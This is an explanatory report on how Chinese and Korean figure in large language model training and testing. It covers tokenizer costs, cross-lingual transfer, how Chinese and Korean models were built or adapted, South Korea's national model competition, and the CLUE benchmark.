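# Chinese and Korean in the training and testing of large language models

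## Why does the language of the training data matter?

Large language models are computer programs that read and write text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Companies trained most of the early models mainly on English text and tested them mainly on English tasks. It was therefore unclear how well these models worked in other languages, and there were few good tools for finding out. Chinese and Korean are useful cases to compare. Chinese has an enormous number of speakers and several leading AI developers, while Korean has far fewer speakers, its own script, and a smaller but active group of developers.

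A model first learns through pretraining. Its developer gathers a large body of text, the pretraining corpus, and splits it into short units called tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single bytes. The model reads a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. After hundreds of billions of these predictions, the model has learned grammar, many facts and some ability to reason. The procedure is the same for every language. How much Korean the model learns depends on the Korean in the corpus and on what transfers from the other languages in it.

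To test a pretrained model, researchers long relied on fine-tuning, which means training it further on thousands of labelled examples of the test task. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3, tested it without any further training. In their zero-shot setting the model gets only an instruction. In the few-shot setting it also gets a handful of worked examples, typically 10 to 100, as part of the text it reads, and its weights stay fixed. (Other researchers also use "few-shot" for fine-tuning on a handful of labelled examples, so it pays to check which one a paper means.)

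A benchmark suite bundles several test tasks under a common scoring procedure. The English suite GLUE, released in 2018, became the model for later ones. It had nine sentence-understanding tasks and one average score. Systems matched its human baseline within about a year, and the test became saturated, meaning that the best models scored too high for it to separate them. SuperGLUE followed in 2019 with eight harder tasks. The Chinese suite CLUE and the Korean suite KLUE took their names and much of their format from these two. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on SuperGLUE with 32 examples per task, and it averaged 71.8. A fine-tuned BERT-Large, an older and much smaller model, scored 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. GPT-3's results varied widely by task. It scored 92.0 on choosing plausible causes and effects, but 49.4, no better than chance, on judging whether a word has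 the same meaning in two sentences.

All of that was in English, and so was nearly all of GPT-3's training text. Brown and colleagues put the English share at 93% by word count. *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021), a paper on the Korean model HyperCLOVA from the internet company Naver, gives a more exact 92.7% and puts Korean at less than 0.02% "by character count". The footnote for the Korean figure links to OpenAI's table of word counts, so the figure may be a share of words rather than characters, though its order of magnitude is not in much doubt.

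### How text becomes tokens

The unit matters because of the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. GPT-3 used byte-level byte-pair encoding (BPE), and most current models use some version of it.

Computers store text as bytes. In UTF-8, the standard encoding on the web, an English letter takes one byte, while a Korean syllable or a common Chinese character takes three. A byte-level tokenizer starts with a vocabulary of 256 tokens, one for each possible byte. A training program finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a large sample of text and adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new token. This step is called a merge. The program then replaces the pair with the new token throughout the sample and repeats the process until the vocabulary reaches a size the developer chose in advance. That size was 50,257 tokens for GPT-2, whose tokenizer GPT-3 inherited, and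 200,019 for o200k, which OpenAI uses now. To tokenize a new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the merges in the order it learned them.

The word "hello" is five bytes. A tokenizer trained mostly on English soon learns to merge these bytes into "he", "ll", "hell" and then "hello", so the word becomes one token. The Korean greeting 안녕하세요 (annyeonghaseyo) also has five characters, but each is a syllable of three bytes, so it starts as 15 bytes. If the training sample contained almost no Korean, the tokenizer has no merges to apply and the greeting stays at 15 tokens, none of which means anything alone. If the tokenizer has learned to join the three bytes of each syllable, the count falls to five. A tokenizer trained on plenty of Korean might need one or two.

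An advantage of this method is that it can represent any text. Kim and colleagues point out that in the older character-level form of BPE, a rare Korean syllable may have no token, so the model cannot read the word that contains it.

The same example shows that a language's share of a corpus depends on the unit counted. If a corpus contains "hello" 99 times and the Korean greeting once, Korean makes up 1% of the words and characters but 2.9% of the bytes. If "hello" is one token and the greeting is 15, Korean makes up 13% of the tokens, though it still carries 1% of the content. Chinese complicates the comparison in other ways, because 你好 ("hello") has only two characters and because Chinese puts no spaces between words, so a word count depends on the software that splits the text. *Language Data Visualization*, a comparison by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, takes its word counts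 from a dataset that uses different splitting programs for different languages. Its English total is an estimate, calculated by dividing 15 trillion tokens by about 1.3 tokens per word.

A language's share of a corpus does not show how much text the corpus contains in that language. A share of 0.02% would be 60 million tokens of the 300 billion GPT-3 trained on, but 2 billion tokens of a 10-trillion-token corpus. A language's share of the corpus may also differ from its share of the text used in training, because developers repeat some sources and use only part of others. GPT-3, for example, trained on its Wikipedia text 3.4 times but on less than half of its filtered web text.

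### What the extra tokens cost

The usual measure here is the token ratio, which is the number of tokens a text takes in one language divided by the number it takes in English. In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) computed this ratio on 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which has been carefully translated into hundreds of languages.

| Tokenizer | Korean | Chinese (simplified) |
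|---|---|---|
| Pythia (open model, 2023) | 3.64 | 1.85 |
| Mistral 7B (2023) | 2.46 | 1.52 |
| OpenAI cl100k (2023) | 2.43 | 1.70 |
| OpenAI o200k (2024) | 1.36 | 1.13 |
| Qwen 2.5 (2024) | 1.46 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 1.55 | 0.84 |

The o200k row shows the tokenizer that OpenAI's current models use, according to *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026). The penalty for Korean has shrunk a lot since 2023. Chinese now needs fewer tokens than English with the tokenizers from two Chinese developers, Qwen and DeepSeek, so the old penalty had little to do with the script. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from another comparison, in which the American model LLaMA-2 needed 3.8 tokens per Chinese word and the Chinese model Baichuan2 needed only 1.6.

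The ratios depend on the kind of text. On news, *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) found ratios for Chinese of 1.26 with o200k and 0.95 with DeepSeek's tokenizer, both higher than on the Declaration. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) used 1,997 parallel news sentences. LLaMA 7B's tokenizer needed an average of 30.5 tokens per sentence in English, 61.4 in Chinese and 98.2 in Korean. About half of the Korean tokens were single bytes, like those in the greeting example. Qwen2.5's tokenizer needed 26.6, 27.2 and 45.7 tokens respectively.

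Providers charge by the token, so at a ratio of 1.36 a job that costs $100 in English costs $136 in Korean. The same answer also takes longer to generate in Korean, because a model usually writes one token at a time and needs 36% more steps. The context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, is also limited in tokens. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) gives the general rule that a ratio of P multiplies the price by P and leaves room for 1/P as much text. With o200k, a window of 128,000 tokens holds Korean text equivalent to about 94,000 tokens of English, up from about 53,000 with the older cl100k.

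The last point also affected GPT-3's testing, because few-shot examples had to fit into its window of 2,048 tokens. At Pythia's ratio of Korean to English tokens, which is a fair estimate for a tokenizer built on English text like GPT-3's, the window holds the Korean equivalent of about 560 English tokens.

However, ratios are a poor guide to prices across companies. Serval measured a lower Chinese ratio for Anthropic's fifth-generation Claude tokenizer (1.15) than for o200k (1.26). But the Claude tokenizer splits all text into smaller pieces, and uses 84,000 tokens for an English sample where o200k uses about 52,000. The Chinese version therefore comes to roughly 97,000 tokens with Claude and 65,000 with o200k.

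Developers can give every language more merges, but only up to a point. Serval trained small tokenizers on English and French and varied only the mix. Raising French from nothing to a quarter of the sample cut its ratio from about 1.8 to 1.17, and raising it to three quarters saved only another 2.3% of French tokens. So a modest share brings most of the gain, although French has the advantage of sharing an alphabet with English. When a tokenizer covers many languages, they share a fixed vocabulary, so improving some can make others worse. When Arimbur and colleagues changed their training sample to favour 44 languages on which their tokenizer trailed o200k, it overtook o200k on 33 more languages but fell behind on eight where it had been ahead, including Korean. Developers can also add tokens to a finished model (vocabulary extension), but they then have to train the model further before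 it can use them.

### Cross-lingual transfer

A model's ability in a language depends on more than that language's share of the training text, because the model can use in one language what it learned in another. Because of this cross-lingual transfer, GPT-3 was useful in other languages even though its training text was mostly English. One set of weights handles all the languages, and the corpus mixes them, sometimes within a single document or sentence. If the model learns to treat a Korean word and its English counterpart similarly, it can apply much of what it learned about one to the other.

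An early sign came from GPT-2. OpenAI had filtered its training corpus to keep only English, but about 10 megabytes of French remained. Brown and colleagues report that the model could still translate between French and English to some degree. This is more an anecdote than an experiment, because nobody varied the amount of French, but the result is hard to explain if the model had to learn everything it needed for translation from those 10 megabytes.

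Translation scores show a limit to transfer between languages. GPT-3 and HyperCLOVA both did worse translating into the language they had seen little of than out of it. On BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, GPT-3 scored 39.5 from Romanian into English when given a few examples, almost level with the best system built for the purpose (39.9). From English into Romanian it scored 21.0, against 38.5 for the best system. Brown and colleagues suspect that the tokenizer, which was built for English, was partly responsible. HyperCLOVA, whose corpus was mostly Korean, scored 31.8 from English into Korean and 10.4 from Korean into English. Kim and colleagues suspect a shortage of English text.

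A language's raw share of the training data is a poor predictor of how well a model performs in that language. A model trained on very little Korean may still solve an algebra problem posed in Korean, because algebra is the same in every language and the English text contains plenty of it. But the model is unlikely to know a detail of Korean tenancy law that appears only on Korean pages. The share is still relevant. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) examined an internal pattern associated with the assistant role in the model Qwen3-32B, and found that the pattern was closer to the English one in languages with a larger share of the web. The link remained after the analysis controlled for how finely the tokenizer splits each language. This is a correlation with an internal measure, not with test scores. Measuring how much ability drops between languages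 requires benchmarks that pose the same questions in each.

### What developers disclose

OpenAI published a table of GPT-3's training text by language. It has published nothing comparable for its current models. The 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes the training data without naming any language. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reproduces that description in full.

The EU's AI Act has since forced slightly more disclosure by requiring providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template for this summary as a "common minimal baseline". Providers use it to describe the languages covered, with particular attention to the official languages of the EU, which do not include Chinese or Korean. They do not have to give proportions,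 and, as Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, nobody audits their answers.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the languages in the training data in one sentence, which cites "strong English coverage" and substantial representation of EU languages and "other languages from around the world". OpenAI used the same sentence in its summaries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The GPT-6 Astra summary gives the amount of text only as "more than 10 trillion tokens", the top band on the form. OpenAI also mentions using models to generate extra training text in languages where specialised data is scarce, but does not name the languages, so even a count of human-written Korean would not show how much Korean the model was trained on.

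Anthropic's (2026) summary for Claude Opus 5 lists Chinese with English, French and Spanish as languages with many speakers, and Korean with Basque and Breton as examples of "comparably lower volumes". It is unclear whether "volumes" refers to speakers or to text, and Korean has tens of millions more speakers than Basque or Breton. The summary gives no percentages.

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin grades these summaries. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* covers 80 of them and lists 46 other models that appear to need a summary but for which the lab could not find one. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4 each got a D+ for usefulness, while a few small European projects got an A+. One of AIAL's complaints about GPT-5.5 is that OpenAI never lists the languages in the training data. An outsider who wants to know how good one of these models is in Korean has to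 test it, because they cannot start from the training data.

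## How were large models built for Chinese and Korean, or extended to them?

A developer who wants a large model that works well in Chinese or Korean can train a new model on that language alone or on a mix of that language and English, train a finished English-centred model further, or train a single model on many languages. These approaches differ in how much text and computing they need and in how they affect the model's English.

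### Training from scratch in one language

*PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) described Chinese models with 2.6, 13 and 200 billion parameters, which had nearly the same design as GPT-3 and were trained on Huawei's Ascend processors. The team knew of only three Chinese corpora of 100 GB or more, the largest about 300 GB, whereas GPT-3 had trained on 570 GB. So they collected almost 80 TB of raw data and filtered it down to 1.1 TB, about two thirds of it web pages and most of the rest e-books.

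Their software removed spam, duplicates, web pages with less than 60% Chinese characters, and pages with more than three of 724 "sensitive words". It also converted traditional characters, the standard script in Taiwan and Hong Kong, to simplified ones, so the model had little chance to learn the traditional script from the web. The team chose between filtering rules by training a small model on samples of the cleaned text and keeping the rules that gave the best predictions on a separate set of good text.

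The largest PanGu-α model took up about 750 GB of memory before training started, and each processor had 30 to 40 GB. The team spread the model over 2,048 processors, then moved it to 1,024 partway through to free the rest for other experiments. When they stopped, its training loss (the average error in predicting the next token) was 2.49 and still falling, compared with 2.58 for the 13-billion-parameter model. Zeng and colleagues call their models "under-trained", and they ran their few-shot tests only on the two smaller ones. The losses do not isolate the effect of size, because the smaller models trained on a different selection of text. PanGu-α showed that a team could train a Chinese model of this size on Chinese hardware, but it is weak evidence of how good such a model can be.

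Naver had an easier time finding text because it runs much of the Korean web. Blog posts made up 49% of HyperCLOVA's corpus of about 560 billion tokens, online communities 15%, news 13%, comments 7%, Naver's question-and-answer site 5% and Korean Wikipedia 0.04%. Few other companies could assemble such a corpus. Kim and colleagues masked phone numbers and other personal details, and from the question-and-answer site they kept only answers that the asker had accepted or a certified expert had written. Training the 82-billion-parameter model on 150 billion tokens, just over a quarter of the corpus, took 13.4 days on 1,024 A100 GPUs, or about 330,000 GPU-hours. The published test scores are for the model at that point in its training.

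The project also included an unusually well-controlled experiment on tokenizers. Korean attaches particles to nouns and endings to verb stems. For example, 학교에서 (*hakgyo-eseo*, "at school") is the noun 학교 plus the particle 에서. Naver's tokenizer first runs a morpheme analyser, a program that finds the boundaries between these parts, and then learns its byte-level merges within them, so no token spans a noun and its particle. Kim and colleagues compared it with a plain byte-level tokenizer and a character-level one, using models of 1.3 billion parameters. F1 is an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 100.

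| Task | Morpheme-aware | Plain byte-level | Character-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topic classification (F1) | 58.67 | 48.32 | 23.94 |
| Reading comprehension (F1) | 72.98 | 70.34 | 66.10 |
| Sentence similarity (F1) | 60.89 | 60.45 | 59.83 |
| English to Korean (BLEU) | 20.03 | 19.95 | 16.73 |
| Korean to English (BLEU) | 3.83 | 4.61 | 3.62 |

Most of the morpheme analyser's benefit is in topic classification, where the model labels news headlines. Headlines are so short that one unreadable word can obscure the topic. The character-level tokenizer, for example, had no token for 젝, a syllable in the Korean word for "project". On the other tasks, the morpheme analyser gained between 0.1 and 2.6 points over plain byte-level tokens, except on Korean-to-English translation, where it lowered the score. That drop is larger than the variation between different sets of worked examples, but a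 score of 4 or 5 means a nearly useless translation anyway.

Even with 82 billion parameters, the model translated poorly from Korean into English, scoring about a quarter of the 40.3 that an ordinary translation system achieved. Only 2% of the model's corpus was English.

Training a model only on Korean can limit even its Korean. The *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024), on Naver's successor model, includes scores for Polyglot-Ko, an open model trained from scratch on Korean. The 12.8-billion-parameter version averaged 27.4 on three Korean benchmarks, close to guessing. Meta's LLaMA 2, an English-centred model of about the same size, averaged 36.6 on the same tests. LLaMA 2 was also trained on far more text, so this is not a fair test of the two corpora, but it shows what a developer loses by leaving out English, which supplies most of the available text.

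### Training on a bilingual mix

In *GLM-130B*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI trained a 130-billion-parameter model on about 200 billion tokens each of Chinese and English. For 95% of the tokens, the model had to fill in blanks, either short gaps inside a text or a long one at its end. The other 5% came from 74 existing datasets rewritten as instructions.

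The team had 96 servers with eight GPUs each for 60 days, or at most 1.1 million GPU-hours, more than three times HyperCLOVA's run. Before the final run, they had more than 30 failed attempts, in which the loss suddenly shot up and training sometimes collapsed. A collapse usually came a few steps after a jump in the gradients (the values used to adjust each weight), and the layer holding the token embeddings usually caused the jump. Scaling that layer's gradients down to a tenth removed most of the spikes. The instability had little to do with Chinese, since teams training OPT-175B, an English model of similar size, ran into it too.

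A drawback specific to bilingual models is that each language gets only part of the training, but GLM-130B's results show little sign of harm from this. Only half of its training was in Chinese, yet it clearly beat ERNIE Titan 3.0 on zero-shot CLUE tasks. ERNIE Titan 3.0 was the largest Chinese model of the time and had twice as many parameters. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not prove that English text helped.

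Naver also moved to a more mixed corpus. HyperCLOVA's was 97% Korean, while HyperCLOVA X was trained on equal parts of Korean text, multilingual text (mostly English) and program code. Its tokenizer is still specialised for Korean. An average Korean web document takes 676 tokens, compared with 1,420 with GPT-4's tokenizer and 2,079 with LLaMA's. English documents take only 2.5% more tokens than with GPT-4's.

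The larger HyperCLOVA X model averaged 72.1 on the three Korean benchmarks and 58.3 on three English ones, while LLaMA 2 with 70 billion parameters averaged 48.9 and 58.3. Naver ran the tests itself, and one of the Korean benchmarks is its own, but a 23-point lead is large enough to allow for some bias. The model was weaker on knowledge of the English-speaking world. It scored 63.6 on TriviaQA, a set of English trivia questions, compared with 75.6 for LLaMA 2. EEVE, a model of only 10.8 billion parameters that a Korean team had adapted from an English-centred one, scored 72.5. The *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* attributes this to the knowledge EEVE inherited from its English-centred base model.

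### Extending an English-centred model

Developers extend an existing model mainly because the new model inherits what the old one learned, and also because it costs less than training from scratch. Meta trained LLaMA, released in 2023, on about 1.4 trillion tokens, nearly all in English and other European languages. Cui, Yang and Yao (2023), in *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca*, adapted it to Chinese with at most 48 mid-range GPUs.

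Cui and colleagues began adapting LLaMA to Chinese by extending its vocabulary. LLaMA's tokenizer had 32,000 tokens, which covered fewer than a thousand Chinese characters, and it broke the rest into bytes. They trained a separate 20,000-token tokenizer on Chinese text and merged the two vocabularies, which left 49,953 tokens after removing duplicates. One sample sentence of 28 characters went from 35 tokens to 16, and Chinese text generally took about half as many tokens as before.

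A language model stores an embedding, which is a list of numbers, for each token as one row of a large matrix. A second matrix of the same size turns the model's output into a probability for each token. Cui and colleagues added 17,953 rows to both matrices, one for each new token, and left the old rows unchanged, so English text started out with the same embeddings as before. The new rows need starting values because the model has not yet been trained on the new tokens. In *Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation*, a later paper on another model, Cui and Yao (2024) averaged the embeddings of the pieces that the old tokenizer would have split each new token into. They found that this worked better than random numbers.

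Next comes continued pretraining: the same next-token prediction as before, now on Chinese text. Cui and colleagues used 20 GB of it for their basic models and 120 GB for a "Plus" version. They kept the cost down with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each large weight matrix W and learns a small correction to it. For an input x, the layer computes

Wx + BAx

where B and A are two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, as many of the matrices in the smallest LLaMA do, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, and together they hold 65,536 numbers. In the Plus version of this model, the team trained 6.2% of the parameters. Nearly all of that share was the two token matrices, which they trained in full.

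The last step is instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests and good answers. Cui and colleagues used 2 to 4.3 million examples, including translation pairs, material from existing Chinese datasets and answers generated by ChatGPT. They called the tuned models Chinese-Alpaca.

The gain from extending a model to Chinese can vary a lot by training step. On C-Eval, a multiple-choice exam in Chinese on which guessing scores 25, LLaMA with 13 billion parameters scored 28.5 without examples in the prompt. Continued pretraining on Chinese raised this to 29.2, and instruction tuning then raised it to 36.7. With five examples, the three scores were 29.6, 33.7 and 34.5, so the pretraining did help, but the benefit was clear only when the prompt included examples. The Plus version, pretrained on six times as much Chinese text, was not clearly better before instruction tuning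 but reached 41.5 after it. Cui and colleagues suggest that tuning brings out the benefit of the extra text. However, the Plus version also had more instruction data, with a new emphasis on science, so the extra text may not explain the improvement.

The effect on English is clearer in the work of Cui and Yao, who adapted Mixtral, a stronger model from the French company Mistral. They used the same 20 GB of Chinese text, about 7 billion tokens, and trained one version with the original tokenizer and one with an extended vocabulary. The scores below are from tests with five examples in the prompt. C-Eval and CMMLU are Chinese exams, and MMLU is an English one.

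| Model | C-Eval | CMMLU | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral before adaptation | 54.6 | 51.6 | 69.0 |
| Original vocabulary, after Chinese pretraining | 54.2 | 51.0 | 67.1 |
| Original vocabulary, after instruction tuning | 55.0 | 53.0 | 69.6 |
| Extended vocabulary, after Chinese pretraining | 48.9 | 46.5 | 65.8 |
| Extended vocabulary, after instruction tuning | 52.5 | 51.7 | 68.6 |

These results are disappointing for a method meant to improve a model's Chinese. Continued pretraining on Chinese slightly lowered the Chinese scores, and the finished model beat the original by 0.4 and 1.4 points. Cui and Yao report that human raters preferred the finished model, but the raters compared it only with the team's own earlier Chinese models, not with the original Mixtral.

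Extending the vocabulary lowered scores on the Chinese exams by up to 5.3 points, and instruction tuning closed only part of the gap. It did cut the number of tokens in Chinese Wikipedia by a third, which makes the model faster and cheaper to use. Scores probably fell partly because the model had to learn 23,296 new embeddings from a fairly small amount of text. The new tokenizer also split that text into fewer tokens, so the model had fewer predictions to learn from. Longer training might have closed the gap. On a small budget, though, the result is a good reason to keep the original tokenizer if the model can already read the language.

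English scores held up well after Chinese pretraining, except on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems in English, where the score fell from 57.6 to zero. The grading program looks for an answer after a row of hash signs, and the model had stopped printing them, so the zero doesn't show that the model had forgotten how to do arithmetic. Instruction tuning brought the score back to 55.7.

### Korean adaptations and the problem of forgetting

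The Korean counterpart is EEVE, which the company Yanolja built from SOLAR, an English-centred model from the Korean startup Upstage. Kim, Choi and Jeong (2024), in *Efficient and Effective Vocabulary Expansion Towards Multilingual Large Language Models*, added 8,960 Korean tokens to SOLAR's 32,000. They set each new token's initial embedding to the average of the embeddings of the existing tokens that had previously represented it. They then trained in seven stages, starting with only the new embeddings and gradually unfreezing the rest, so that the untrained tokens would not disrupt what the model had already learned. This took about 2 billion tokens. For instruction tuning, they used English datasets translated into Korean.

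Naver's tests for HyperCLOVA X included EEVE, two Korean adaptations of LLaMA 2, and the models they were built on. Each average below covers three benchmarks.

| Model before and after adaptation | Korean average | English average |
|---|---|---|
| SOLAR 10.7B to EEVE 10.8B | 54.5 → 60.1 | 55.2 → 54.6 |
| LLaMA 2 13B to LLaMA 2 KoEn 13B | 36.6 → 43.6 | 43.7 → 37.8 |
| LLaMA 2 7B to LLaMA 2 Ko 7B | 27.3 → 28.2 | 35.8 → 27.7 |

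EEVE gained 5.6 points in Korean and lost 0.6 in English. Most of the gain came from HAE-RAE Bench, a test of Korean vocabulary, history and general knowledge, where the score rose from 60.6 to 73.3. On KMMLU, a broad exam with many technical subjects, the score rose by less than two points. This is roughly what one would expect if an English-centred model already has the technical knowledge and mainly lacks facts about Korea. Both models were tested in instruction-tuned versions, so the scores do not separate the effect of the new vocabulary from that of the tuning. The comparison also did not include EEVE's recipe without vocabulary extension, so it does not contradict the result for Mixtral.

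The smaller LLaMA 2 adaptation gained less than a point in Korean and lost eight points in English, and its MMLU score dropped from 46.2 to 30.1. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new text overwrites weights that the model needed for the old text.

The usual remedy is replay, which means mixing some of the old kind of text into the new. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, tested it by continuing to train a small English model on German. The model did about as well as one trained on both languages from the start when a quarter of the training text was replayed from the English corpus and the learning rate was suitable. The Korean table may show the same effect. The 13-billion-parameter adaptation, trained on Korean and English, lost six points in English, while the 7-billion-parameter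 one, trained mainly on Korean, lost eight. But the models also differ in size, so this is weak evidence. EEVE's small loss suggests that gradual unfreezing and a short training run can also protect a model's English.

Developers who extend somebody else's model are also limited by its licence, its undisclosed training data and the behaviour it has already learned, whatever training method they use.

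### Training one model on many languages

Large companies now mostly train a single model for all their markets. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes models with up to 235 billion parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects, up from 29 in the previous generation. To get enough text, Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to extract text from documents and to write synthetic textbooks, question-answer pairs and code. The report lists the languages but doesn't give each one's share of the tokens.

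Even one percent of Qwen3's corpus would be 360 billion tokens, nearly as many as GLM-130B was trained on in total. A multilingual model also benefits from cross-lingual transfer, and its developer has to build and maintain only one system. However, most organisations can't afford to build such a model, and speakers of smaller languages have no say in the mix of training data.

Languages also share a model's limited capacity. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, kept a model's size fixed and increased the number of languages from 7 to 100. Adding a few languages helped at first, especially for languages with little text, but average accuracy on a test of sentence understanding then fell from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100. A bigger model reduces the problem, so it matters less for today's largest models than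 for small ones that run on a phone.

In Naver's comparison, the tokenizer of Google's multilingual Gemma used an average of 1,019 tokens per Korean document, although it has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. HyperCLOVA X's tokenizer used 676, with a vocabulary less than half the size.

Wen-Yi, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *How Chinese are Chinese Language Models?*, tested six open models from Chinese companies on 18 languages and could not distinguish their performance from that of international models. Their follow-up, *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (2025), covered Asian regional languages and Chinese minority languages. The Chinese and Western models' scores across languages had a correlation of 0.93, and the Chinese models were better only in Mandarin. Some of them could not identify Uyghur or Kazakh, though they handled French and German well. This is probably because developers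 everywhere collect text from much the same web. If so, a Chinese model has no automatic advantage in Korean. These studies predate the current models, and a developer could improve a model's coverage of a language by deliberately collecting more text in it.

### Korean models since 2025

Korean developers now mostly train models from scratch on a mix of Korean and English text. This requires far more Korean text than is available on the web, so they have started to generate some themselves.

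Naver trained HyperCLOVA X THINK (2025), a model that reasons at length before it answers, on about 6 trillion tokens of Korean and English plus synthetic Korean text. The telecom company KT also used synthetic text for Mi:dm 2.0, a pair of bilingual models with 11.5 and 2.3 billion parameters and a tokenizer made for Korean. Upstage trained Solar Open (2026), a bilingual model with 102 billion parameters, on about 20 trillion tokens and synthesised 4.5 trillion tokens for that run. LG's K-EXAONE (2026), with 236 billion parameters, covers Korean, English, Spanish, German, Japanese and Vietnamese.

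KORMo (2025), an academic project, offers the most direct evidence on whether so much synthetic text does harm. Its developers trained a bilingual 10.8-billion-parameter model from scratch and published the data along with the weights. Synthetic text made up 68.74% of the Korean training data. They found no instability or decline in quality during pretraining, provided the synthetic text was varied enough. This answers the worry that a model will degrade when it learns from the output of other models, but not the worry that generated text can only pass on what the generating model already knows. If that model is weak on Korean law or local history, trillions of extra tokens will not fill the gap unless the developer gives it Korean documents to work from.

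The newest models are much larger. SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, up from 519 billion in its predecessor, according to 안 and 서 (2026) in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*. The second version of LG's K-EXAONE is more than three times the size of the first, as 박 (2026) reported in *'K-엑사원' 독파모 3차수 진출…LG "글로벌 프런티어 AI 도전"*. Both companies were competing for state support at the time.

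### South Korea's state programme

The South Korean government launched a competition in June 2025 to develop a national foundation model, a general-purpose model that domestic companies and public agencies could build on. It initially selected five teams and aimed for at least 95% of the performance of the leading global models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*).

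Four teams took part in the second round of judging, in August 2026. Benchmarks counted for 40 of the 100 points, expert reviews for 35 and user tests for 25. Of the benchmark points, 25 came from an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis and 15 from tests by a Korean government agency. The index combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and similar skills, none specifically about Korean. Motif 3, from the startup Motif Technologies, scored 47 on the index, ahead of Upstage's Solar Open 2 (37), A.X K2 (35) and K-EXAONE 2.0 (31), according to 서 (2026), in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)*.

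The government nevertheless eliminated Motif. In the full results (최, 안 and 서, 2026, *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*), SK Telecom came first with 70.6 points, followed by Upstage with 69.9, LG with 69.0 and Motif with 65.8. Motif had the best benchmark total but the lowest marks from both experts and users. Users gave it 14.1 points and the other teams between 18.1 and 19.1, a gap of at least 4 points, which is more than the 3.2 that separated Motif from LG overall. The judges evidently valued things that the international index does not measure, but the scores do not show whether the quality of the models' Korean was one of them.

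By October 2026 a third round was under way, and the government planned to pick two finalists in February 2027. Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, quotes the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, on plans for a separate programme to build a frontier model, which would start in March 2027 with a budget of 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion). The existing project now has the lower goal of getting closer to the open-weight models in use around the world, which anyone can download. Officials acknowledged that rapid progress abroad, particularly Anthropic's Claude Mythos, had changed the competition.

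Bae argues that the two programmes serve different needs. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts this will last, because companies and public agencies will probably choose the stronger model once it exists. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to say what the frontier programme should achieve and by when, since "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". He also recommends that the government consider upgrading existing models and avoid paying twice for the same datasets.

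## What did the CLUE suite and its few-shot variants measure?

Until 2020, teams building Chinese models had no standard way to compare them. Each team picked its own Chinese datasets, and the well-known suites, GLUE and SuperGLUE, were in English. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2020) therefore put together a Chinese suite, *CLUE* (Chinese Language Understanding Evaluation).

### The nine CLUE tasks

Good tasks were hard to find, even though Chinese has so many speakers. Xu and colleagues searched the literature and asked Chinese language-technology researchers to propose tasks. They rejected proposals that were poorly defined or that they did not count as language understanding, such as picking out names in a text. They wanted tasks that were hard but not impossible for existing models, and ideally some that tested features peculiar to Chinese. They chose seven existing datasets and built two more,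 CLUEWSC2020 and CSL. All nine use text originally written in Chinese, so CLUE is a native benchmark.

The table gives scores at launch, as percentages of correct answers. They are for RoBERTa-wwm-ext-large, a relative of BERT that had the highest average of the nine models tested.

| Task | What the model has to do | Best model | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| TNEWS | Sort a news headline into one of 15 topics | 58.6 | 71.0 |
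| IFLYTEK | Sort an app description into one of 119 categories | 63.0 | 66.0 |
| CLUEWSC2020 | Decide whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | 81.4 | 98.0 |
| AFQMC | Decide whether two customer-service questions mean the same | 76.6 | 81.0 |
| CSL | Decide whether all the keywords given for a paper are genuine | 82.1 | 84.0 |
| OCNLI | Decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither | 78.2 | 90.3 |
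| CMRC 2018 | Find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage | 76.6 | 92.4 |
| ChID | Choose the idiom that fits a blank | 85.4 | 87.1 |
| C³ | Answer multiple-choice questions from exams for learners of Chinese | 72.3 | 96.0 |
| Average | | 74.90 | 85.09 |

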